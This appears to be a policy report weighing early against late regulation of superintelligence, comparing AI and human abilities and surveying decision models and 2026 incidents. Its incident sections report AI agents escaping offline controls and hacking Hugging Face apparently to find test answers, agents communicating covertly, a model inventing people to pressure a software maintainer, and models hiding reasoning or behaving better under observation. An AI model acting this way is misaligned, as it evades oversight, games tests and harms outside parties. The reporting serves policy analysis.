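Chen and colleagues hold that the leading models meet the first two levels. On the first, GPT-4.5 convinced judges in a Turing test that it was human 73% of the time in March 2025. They did not claim that models had reached the third level, and said general intelligence doesn't require it.

Many researchers have disagreed. Chen and colleagues themselves cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a summary of the commentary, reports that 76% of leading researchers surveyed thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is limited evidence against Chen and colleagues because respondents were making a prediction about one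 method, before most of the results above, and developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning as well as on scale.

The unevenness of AI's abilities gives critics a better argument. A person who can do research-level mathematics can nearly always learn to run a project, notice that the client has changed her mind, and remember next month what went wrong. A model that proves theorems may still fail three quarters of the time at a particular kind of coding. Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that much more work was needed to understand what they can do. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of paid work, so a model might complete tasks that take a person a month in one job but only ten-minute tasks in another.

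People's failures are also easier to anticipate than those of AI models. METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of just over two hours always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer who has watched a new accountant handle a tax return has some idea what else she can do, but a model's success at one two-hour task is a poor guide to how it will handle the next.

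Much of this dispute is about the word "general". Chen and colleagues have a strong case if it means doing as well as an ordinary person across most subjects, but the OpenAI and METR findings count against them if it means being able to replace an experienced person in most jobs. On either reading, the evidence does not fit the stricter term, superintelligence, because a system that can't reliably tell a good research proposal from a bad one does not exceed people in almost every kind of thinking.

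### Strength, speed and balance

Machines have long been stronger and faster than people, but they had been unable to move on legs over ordinary ground as animals do.

When Beijing held a half marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025, the winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours 40 minutes and needed battery changes on the way. Most of the robots didn't finish. A year later, a robot built by the phone maker Honor navigated for itself and won in 50 minutes 26 seconds. That was faster than the human world record of 57 minutes 20 seconds, which Jacob Kiplimo had set in Lisbon the month before.

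The record is an achievement in balance and endurance, but a narrow one. Honor built the machine to run, and the organisers gave robots their own lane. Robots compared less well with people over 100 metres when they last raced that distance at a major event with published times, the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2025. The fastest took 21.5 seconds, more than twice Usain Bolt's 9.58. The gap in the half marathon closed quickly, so the gap over 100 metres may have closed since then.

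Drone racing tests reactions more than strength. Pilots steer small aircraft through gates at high speed, watching through an onboard camera. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich reported in *Nature* that their autonomous drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three champions. Swift flew under controlled lighting on a course it had trained for. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, using a single forward-facing camera, beat three former world champions in a knockout competition in Abu Dhabi on a track its developers had not designed.

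Table tennis adds an opponent who is trying to be unpredictable. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 matches against people. It beat every beginner and lost to every advanced player. Sony's robot, Ace, is much better. Sony's researchers reported in *Nature* in April 2026 that it had won three of five matches against elite amateurs and lost both of its matches against professionals. Sony has since announced wins over professionals. Cameras all around the table track the ball and its spin, which gives Ace an advantage no person has. Ace is also a fixed installation, so it can't move to another table by itself.

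### Hands and unfamiliar places

Handling objects is easiest for robots in factories, where the same parts arrive in the same place all day. Over about eleven months up to the autumn of 2025, humanoid robots from the American company Figure loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Their target was to load three parts in 37 seconds and place more than 99% of parts correctly in each shift. Figure's robots have also sorted parcels, turning each one so that a scanner could read its label. In June 2025 they took about four seconds per parcel, close to a person's pace, and turned the label the right way about 95% of the time.

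A worker who misplaced one parcel in twenty would probably be reprimanded. Still, automating jobs like these is feasible, and improving accuracy looks like an engineering problem.

Homes are harder for robots because every kitchen is different and hasn't been arranged for a machine. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, tested its robots in homes that had not appeared in their training data. The robots could put dishes in a sink or make a bed, but they were slow and often made mistakes. In November the company let a newer model learn from its own attempts and from people's corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this training more than doubled the amount of work the robot completed and roughly halved its failures.

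The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a 2025 contest, gives a more systematic comparison. Entrants had to make a simulated robot do 50 household chores, many of which took minutes and involved several rooms. People had already done every chore by steering the same robot, to provide training examples. The winning program scored 26%, including credit for partly finished chores. Since the people and the program used the same body, the gap came from how the program controlled it.

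### Why physical skill has lagged

Hans Moravec, a Canadian roboticist, observed in 1988 that it was easier to make computers play checkers like an adult than see and move like a one-year-old. He thought this was because evolution had refined perception and movement in animals over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning was recent. On this view, people find walking easy only because they inherit most of the ability. This explains why people misjudge which tasks are hard, but not why machines have been slow to learn to see and move, which has more ordinary causes.

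One reason robots lag behind language models is a shortage of data. Developers train language models on most of the public internet, which would take a person about 100,000 years to read without a break. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, calls the difference between this and what robots have a "100,000-year data gap". Physical Intelligence trained its first general model on about 10,000 hours of robot movement, a little over a year. Another company, Generalist, reported 270,000 hours in November 2025, or about 31 years. People have also never written down most of what they know how to do with their hands, and video leaves out details such as how hard someone grips a jar to open it.

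Physical trials are also slow. A model learning to program can try thousands of solutions at once, with results in seconds. A robot arm that needs a minute per attempt would take almost two years to make a million attempts, and someone has to put the objects back each time and repair whatever breaks.

Robots can learn quickly in simulation when the physics is simple. Swift learned to race in about 50 minutes of computing, which covered more than three weeks of simulated flight. The method suits legged robots and drones because programmers can model a rigid body moving through air or over firm ground quite accurately. They are much worse at simulating a wet plate, a tangled cable or a shirt, which is probably why robots learned to run before they learned to fold laundry.

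The last cause is hardware. The palm side of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and the hand heals when scratched. Robot hands have far fewer sensors and wear out. In October 2025 Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO, a household robot made by 1X, while a 1X employee steered it remotely. NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. A person was in control, so the delay must have come from the body and the remote link.

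However, researchers at Stanford showed in 2024 that a person steering a pair of fairly cheap robot arms could cook shrimp and clean up a spill, so better bodies alone would not be enough. If software is the larger obstacle, physical skill could improve quickly once robots in use supply training data, because a company can copy a new skill to all its robots overnight. Progress will follow the slower pace of manufacturing if hands are the larger obstacle. The BEHAVIOR result suggests that the main obstacle is software, while the NEO test suggests that it is hardware.

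### What "outstrip" is true of now

| Task | Best machine result | Human comparison | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks with checkable answers | Completes half of those that take a person up to 27 hours | Skilled professionals new to the task | November 2026 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Proved by Claude with a mathematician | Unproved for 167 years | November 2026 |
| Research tasks of two to four hours at OpenAI | 46% completed without help | OpenAI's own researchers | November 2026 |
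| Forecasting world events | 0.26 points per question behind | Ten professional forecasters | May–August 2026 |
| Judging research proposals | 60% agreement with experts | 77% for people | August 2026 |
| Half marathon on two legs | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s, world record | April 2026 |
| 100 metres on two legs | 21.5 s | 9.58 s, world record | August 2025 |
| Drone racing | Won a knockout competition | Three former world champions | April 2025 |
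| Table tennis | Won 3 of 5 matches against elite amateurs | Lost both matches against professionals | Published April 2026 |
| Sorting parcels | About 4 s each, 95% with the label the right way round | Similar speed | June 2025 |
| Household chores in simulation | 26% | People steering the same robot finished the chores | 2025 |

Machines are now better than nearly everyone at finding proofs, at well-specified programming and at many physical tasks that require speed, power or endurance on a prepared course. They forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. They are still worse than competent people at judging open-ended work and at using their hands in unfamiliar places. The results for physical tasks are mostly older than those for thought, and some may already be out of date because robots have been improving quickly.

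The tasks in the table are also not a fair sample of what people do. Researchers choose tests that are easy to score, and companies announce the contests they win. To show that AI surpasses people in thought generally, someone with no stake in the result would have to draw tasks at random from paid and unpaid work, including work that only an experienced colleague can judge. Models and experienced people would need the same background information, and judges shouldn't know which did the work. If the models won on nearly every type of task and made serious mistakes no more often than the people, the claim that AI surpasses people in thought generally would be true.

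GDPval, a test OpenAI introduced in 2025, gives AI models tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals then compare the models' work with that of experienced workers, without knowing which is which. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the workers on 71% of the tasks. But each task came with the necessary files and a clear request, so GDPval did not test whether a model can find out what a client wants, which is often the hardest part of a job.

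Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested testing a robot's physical ability by having it walk into a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. A stricter test would use a few hundred randomly chosen homes and workplaces, with ordinary tools and a list of chores that the robot's makers had not seen. To pass, the robot would have to finish as many chores as a person does, as fast and with no more breakages.

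People could lose control of AI before it surpasses them in every kind of thinking or in physical ability. An AI that was far better than people at hacking, persuasion and AI research could be very dangerous even if it had poor philosophical judgment. It wouldn't need a body either, as long as it could pay people to do physical work or trick them into doing it.

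## How to weigh acting too early against acting too late

AI's abilities are so uneven that legislators can't tell from today's systems when a dangerous one will arrive, or whether one ever will. Scholars of technology, law and economics were weighing early against late action long before anyone drafted a bill on superintelligence.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow.

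Collingridge used the car as his example, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted smog or the effects of leaded petrol. By the time the harms were clear, so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless. He advised people to prefer "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo easily. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that later writers have neglected some of his other remedies, such as keeping several technical options open and managing how entrenched a technology becomes.

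Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that people who can't predict anything can't know how much to spend on it. An engineer in 1908 who didn't foresee smog could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it. Croy concludes that Collingridge's advice works only if people can make some predictions, and he thinks they usually can.

AI differs from the car in two ways that favour acting earlier than the car example suggests. First, legislators already know at least one kind of harm to look for, loss of control, though they don't know how likely it is or how it would happen. Second, it might be impossible to bring a superintelligence under control late, whereas with cars this was only slow and costly.

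### The precautionary principle

Environmental lawyers have a principle for acting before the evidence is complete. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, which environmentalists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. The Rio version would allow a legislature to require safety tests for AI today. The Wingspread version is closer to the Statement on Superintelligence, which demands scientific consensus on safety before superintelligence is developed.

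The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the stronger version of the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he calls it "literally paralyzing" because regulation creates risks too. Applied to AI, it would forbid building superintelligence, which might escape control, but also forbid banning it, since a ban might delay cures or let a hostile state build it first. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. For example, they mind losses more than missed gains and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. Films have made rebellious machines easier to imagine than the particular patients who will die because a drug has not been discovered.

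Sunstein later proposed two narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later. When the worst outcome would be catastrophic, they should take special precautions, partly because people tend to underestimate the expected harm from catastrophes. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno applied similar reasoning to AI in The Hastings Center's *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?* He suggested reviewing critical steps in advance, as regulators do with clinical trials, because once superhuman AI arrives, "a recall may be beside the point".

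Sunstein (2010) notes in *Irreversibility* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time doesn't run backwards. A patient's death while a regulator deliberates is as irreversible as a death caused by a machine. Sunstein distinguishes two narrower meanings of the word, the loss of flexibility and the loss of something unique. Losing control of a superintelligence would be irreversible in both senses.

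### Option value on both sides

Accepting a loss to keep a choice open can make sense when people expect to learn something before they have to choose. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why this matters for developments that destroy a natural area. Suppose a dam would be worth 10, but would flood a valley that has a 30% chance of turning out to be worth 30. The expected loss is 9, so building now appears to gain 1. Now suppose a year of study would reveal the valley's true value, but the delay would reduce the dam's worth to 9. A planner who waits has a 70% chance of building the dam and gaining 9, for an average gain of 6.3, so waiting is much better even for a planner who doesn't mind taking risks. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

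Both sides of the AI debate can argue for delaying a choice that is hard to reverse. Those worried about superintelligence can say that restricting it now keeps the option to stop, since people can still build it later. Those worried about premature law can say that waiting keeps the option to build freely and to write a better statute later. Laws can also be hard to undo, as the long fight over American encryption controls showed.

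A bad law is easier to undo than a loss of control over AI. But the value of keeping options open also depends on what people will learn and when. The option to legislate later is worthless if the legislature learns of the danger too late to act.

### A worked example

A simple model with two periods shows how these considerations combine. In the first period, a legislature either adopts rules or waits. In the second, an uncontrollable system may appear. The model has six inputs:

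- *p* is the chance that someone builds an uncontrollable system.
- *L* is the loss if that happens with no rules in force.
- *c* is the cost of the rules, including any useful products they delay.
- *w* is the chance that, if such a system is coming, a warning arrives in time for the legislature to act on it.
- *e0* is the share of the loss that early rules would prevent.
- *e1* is the share that rules adopted after a warning would prevent.

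A legislature that acts now certainly pays *c*, and still expects to lose whatever its rules fail to prevent. Its expected total cost is:

c + pL(1 − e0)

A legislature that waits pays for rules only if the danger is real and the warning comes, which has a chance of *pw*. If no warning comes, it suffers the whole loss. Its expected total cost is:

pwc + pL(1 − w·e1)

Acting now is better when the first total is smaller. Taking *pL* from both sides and rearranging gives the rule:

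pL(e0 − w·e1) > c(1 − pw)

The left side is the extra loss that acting now prevents, and the right side is the extra cost of acting now. The table uses invented numbers, with *p* = 0.05, *L* = 100 and *c* = 2 in every case.

| Case | w | e0 | e1 | Extra loss prevented | Extra cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning likely | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.92 | Wait |
| Warning unlikely | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.98 | Act now, barely |
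| Warning unlikely and early rules clumsy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.98 | Wait |

Raising *w* only slightly, from 0.2 to 0.21, would reverse the second result. In the third case, legislators expect to write much better rules once they have seen the danger, and that expected improvement outweighs the low chance of a warning.

A larger loss can change the answer. If *L* were 1,000, acting now would be better in all three cases. But *L* only multiplies the difference between *e0* and *w·e1*. If later rules would prevent more than early ones, even allowing for the chance of no warning, that difference is negative and a larger loss strengthens the case for waiting. Someone could therefore believe that superintelligence might kill everyone and still have good reason to wait, if they expected a clear warning and thought early rules would mostly be aimed at the wrong things. The dispute is then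 more about *w*, *e0* and *e1* than about how bad the disaster would be.

The rule assumes that a legislature that acts early cannot later replace its first rules. If those rules were corrigible, as Collingridge advises, and the legislature could replace clumsy ones after a warning at no extra cost, they would matter only when no warning came, and the left side would become pL·e0(1 − w). This is positive as long as early rules do some good and a warning isn't certain, so acting now is always better if the loss is large enough. In the third case, the loss needed to justify acting now falls from about 220 to 165.

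Climate economists have found much the same pattern. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better when learning is slow and a tipping point could come soon.

### Economists' models of when to regulate

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may cause a disaster. They assume that some industries could not abandon the technology after a disaster, and that the damage increases with the technology's capability. In their model, people learn about the risk only by waiting, and each year without a disaster makes them more confident that none is coming. Adopting the technology more widely doesn't speed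 up the learning or make a disaster more likely.

The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage. The numerical example starts with a 20% chance of disaster. That is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because it also covers lesser misuses. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the industries using the technology can't switch back. People's estimate of the chance of disaster then falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to 3% after 40. If the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

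If the technology raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A more productive technology should spread more slowly because it would also do more damage in a disaster. And since most of its benefits lie far in the future, a delay of a few years loses little of their total value. This holds only when the damage would exceed what the technology produces. When the damage is smaller, faster growth favours faster adoption.

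Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly when they don't bear all the damage it causes. A government could correct this with taxes that differ between industries, or by keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until it has proved fairly safe. They warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions and that the true values are very uncertain.

Their central assumption about learning is doubtful for superintelligence. A decade without harm is reassuring if a dangerous technology would probably have done harm by then, but much less so if the danger is a system that behaves well until it can take control, as Cohen and colleagues fear. The 40- and 60-year figures are also for adoption across an economy, so a legislature can't use them to decide how long to delay building a particular model.

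Two newer models are closer to current proposals. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo assume that people learn about a technology by using it as well as by waiting. Their regulator doesn't know what a company has privately learned, or how far the company's interests differ from the public's. The regulator's best guarantee against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which uses the latest evidence to cap how far the company may scale up by each date. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. That is attractive after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but the proof assumes that the regulator pursues the public interest and doesn't give in to lobbying.

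In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies whether a regulator can promise limits on both danger and delay. The answer depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Gan takes most of his figures from the AI Futures Project, which in one worked example puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development runs at full speed for a year and a half.

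Gan's main policy is for a company to do safety research first and then develop its models at the original pace. Growth in computing power reduces the disadvantage of starting late. In his scenario, computing power quadruples each year, so a company that starts a year late can do the same development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

Even if safety research is only just productive enough for both promises to be kept, this policy cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two years. If the regulator knew that research was as productive as Gan's central estimate, seven and a half months of safety research would be enough, and customers would lose about 4%. If research is much less productive, no policy can keep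 both promises. Gan points out that a pause which begins late can't undo the risks people have already run.

In the worked example, early rules that allow more time for research have a high *e0* only if the research succeeds. The percentages are illustrative and rest on one group's judgments, but they show that a regulator could benefit greatly from measuring how productive safety research is.

### What delay costs people now alive

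In the worked example, the harm from rules is only a fiftieth of the possible loss. That might be reasonable for reporting duties or safety tests, but a permanent ban on superintelligence could do far more harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that building it is less like Russian roulette than risky surgery for a fatal illness, because everyone now alive will die without it.

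He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would give them 1,400. Launching the superintelligence at once would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40.

This argument compares launching immediately with never launching, so it counts against a permanent ban much more than against a delay. Bostrom writes that about 170,000 people die each day, or roughly 0.75% of humanity over a year. If a successful launch would save everyone still alive, a one-year delay would be worth it for people now living once it cut the chance of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points. Reducing the risk from 10% to 9% would be enough.

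In his timing model, the best course is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He recommends longer delays when the initial danger is high and safety improves slowly.

The calculation leaves out people not yet born, who would lose everything in a catastrophe and little from a delay. Bostrom said in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong that he would not argue that counting only existing people was correct, but thought it might form part of a better view. Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, wrote in *Full speed ahead* that he found this kind of case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

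### When nobody can agree on the probability

Acemoglu and Lensman cite a median expert estimate of 10% for the danger, and the AI Futures Project's estimate is 75%. Narayanan and Kapoor think no estimate has a sound basis. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't resolve this disagreement, because their regulator and company start with the same estimate.

Legislators may not need to agree on *p*, since they only have to know whether it is above the level at which acting becomes worthwhile. Solving the rule for *p* gives that level:

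p = c / [L(e0 − w·e1) + cw]

In the second case of the worked example, the threshold for supporting the rules is a probability of about 5%, so someone who puts the probability at 10% and someone who puts it at 75% should both vote for them. In the first case, where a warning is likely, the threshold is about 17%, so the two would vote differently.

They might also agree on a cheaper step, such as an agency to monitor AI companies. Suppose that in the second case the agency cost 0.25 and its monitoring raised the chance of a usable warning from 0.2 to 0.8. Setting up the agency and waiting would then be better than either adopting the rules now or simply waiting, for anyone who put *p* between about 1% and 15%. People who disagree widely could therefore support the agency, but only if monitoring really does produce warnings that a legislature can use. Their agreement also depends on the size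 of the loss. If *L* were 1,000, anyone who put *p* above about 2% should want the rules immediately.

Another approach is to ignore *p* and choose the policy with the least bad worst outcome. In the second case, the worst outcome is a loss of 52 after acting now (2 from the rules and 50 from the halved danger) and 100 after waiting, so this approach favours acting. But it gives a one-in-a-million danger the same weight as a likely one. It also leads back to Sunstein's paralysis if the rules might cause a catastrophe, for instance by letting a dictatorship build superintelligence first. Worst-case reasoning is therefore more convincing for duties to report incidents than for a permanent ban by one country, because reporting duties would mostly just waste money if the danger proved imaginary.

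## Whether a warning would leave time to legislate

Waiting makes sense only if lawmakers would probably get a warning in time to act on it. The chance of such a warning is *w* in the worked example. In July 2026, AI agents attacked outside organisations during two separate safety tests. These attacks are a useful test case because companies and governments have since had more than four months to respond.

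### Two tests that went wrong

The larger incident began while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability. Its agents got around the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack anyone. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been communicating. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

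OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem and resumed training, but that the behaviour returned within days.

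Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its models' part in it on 21 July, about eight weeks after its staff saw the first signs. Legislators had no way of knowing about the problem during that time.

The second incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) between 25 and 28 July. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of discovering the problem and found no resulting harm.

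AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. If a specialist testing body can fall behind, a legislature that looks at AI a few times a year is likely to fall further behind.

### What companies and governments did next

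| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Two members of Congress announce the AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed |
| Late August | Alabama's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI | Binding, under existing law |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings and new safety rules | Voluntary |
| 3 and 8 September | American and British legislators introduce bans on superintelligence | Proposed |
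| 9 September | California enacts two laws on AI auditing | Binding, but the register of auditors is not due until 2029 |
| 18 September | California's governor orders state agencies to draft AI safety rules | Binding on the agencies |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord with the White House | Voluntary |
| Mid-October | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic | Binding, under existing law |
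| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Under existing law; undecided |
| 3 December | The White House and the companies set deadlines for the accord | Voluntary |
| Early December | Members of Congress publish three bills on frontier AI | Proposed |

OpenAI changed its own practices fastest. It paused some training, put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold, and extended automatic monitoring of its models' reasoning. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These changes are useful, but OpenAI can reverse them, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

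Members of Congress also moved quickly at first. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a response to a serious incident. The sponsors already had a draft dated 13 July, before the break-in became public (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). One of them, Ted Lieu, said on 6 August that Congress needed to pass the bill "this year" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Congress had not passed it by early December.

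Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by mid-September senators were negotiating a broader bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. According to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, an Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely prompted the talks. An insider's warning may therefore move some legislators more than a technical report does.

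Legislators introduced California's two new statutes in early 2025, before the incidents, so the statutes were not a fast response to them. One sets criteria for designating independent bodies to verify AI systems, and the other creates the register of auditors (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). The governor's order was a response to the incidents. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, including a "kill switch".

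The White House accord is only "morally binding" (quoted in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The AI companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

The binding steps against developers all relied on powers that officials already had in July. The FTC used its power to investigate possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's public nuisance law. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes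 after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

This partly supports the critics of early rules, since existing law did allow officials to act. But it also supports the case for early rules. Officials could act within weeks because earlier legislatures had given them broad powers before anyone knew what those powers would be needed for.

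### Comparing the speed of law with the speed of AI

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a little over 39 months later. The EU could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models for another two years.

METR found in November that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months or so. If that continues, they would double about 6.7 times in the two years a bill might take to pass, a roughly hundredfold increase. Models that now manage 27-hour tasks would then manage tasks of about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

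They would not necessarily be a hundred times as powerful or dangerous, because a time horizon measures task length, and METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. The trend may also not hold. But even if horizons doubled only every seven months, as METR estimated in 2025, they would grow about elevenfold in two years, and the law would still apply to models far beyond those its drafters had studied.

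The delay continues after a bill passes. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three December bills, all of which would let the federal government block dangerous models. It rates the SAFE AI Act the strongest, because that bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast models gain capabilities. But most of the Act's measures would start only 18 months after passage, or five doublings at the current rate. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, two years after the break-in.

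Its sponsors partly addressed this problem by letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. An emergency power can start sooner than a full testing system because it needs fewer staff and less detailed standards, but officials would still need to know which model to stop.

### Laws passed within weeks

Legislatures can move much faster after a shock.

| Shock | Law | Time between them |
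|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act, 26 October 2001 | 45 days |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, 3 October 2008 | 18 days |
| Christchurch mosque shootings, 15 March 2019 | New Zealand's ban on most semi-automatic firearms, 11 April 2019 | 27 days |
| US national emergency over Covid-19, 13 March 2020 | CARES Act, 27 March 2020 | 14 days |

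By contrast, nearly 20 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had passed no law in response. In each of the four cases above, the harm was obvious to the public and the government wanted a law. The Hugging Face break-in, however, killed no one, and President Trump opposed new regulation. Congress's inaction is therefore weak evidence of how it would react to an AI disaster with thousands of victims.

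A law passed quickly after a near miss could help against loss of control only if the shock were bad enough to persuade a majority but still left people able to enforce the law. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals for a week might meet both conditions. An AI system that hid its intentions until it could take control would cause no such shock beforehand.

Speed also affects what a law contains. In 2008 Congress let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion on troubled assets, chiefly bad mortgage investments. Less than two weeks later the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks instead, which the law's broad wording allowed. Legislators in a hurry often have to give officials this much discretion, and the same discretion over AI would be easy to abuse.

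A bill drafted in advance can avoid some of this. In the autumn of 1937, an untested American medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people. Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933, and in June 1938 President Roosevelt signed one that required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The deaths persuaded Congress to act, but much of the drafting was already done. The bills now before Congress could likewise give legislators a draft to work from later, even if none of them passes soon.

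### Whether outsiders would see the danger

Legislators mostly judge AI by the products they can use, but companies keep their strongest models to themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They said these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, that many employees no longer believe the models can be safely released, and that some think training should stop.

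The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't check how large the gap is. But an unreleased model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic used another in proving the Riemann hypothesis. Mills also reports that no internal model has yet surpassed people in virtually every field. If one did, the public might learn of it from an announcement, a leak or an accident. Anthropic told her that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

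Even the companies may not see the danger clearly. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers check this text for signs of trouble. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story". If they are right, monitoring that would have caught July's agents might miss later ones.

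Models that suspect they are being tested create a similar problem. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, published on 23 October, AISI replayed the scenario in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone can't show whether they have become safer or just behave better when they think someone is watching.

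AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* described tests of what a model will choose to do as "still nascent" in November 2025. Tests of what a model can do are more mature, but they can also fail. Six months passed between METR's warning about the 16-hour limit of its tasks and its results from a harder set. During those months, its measurements were least reliable for the most capable models.

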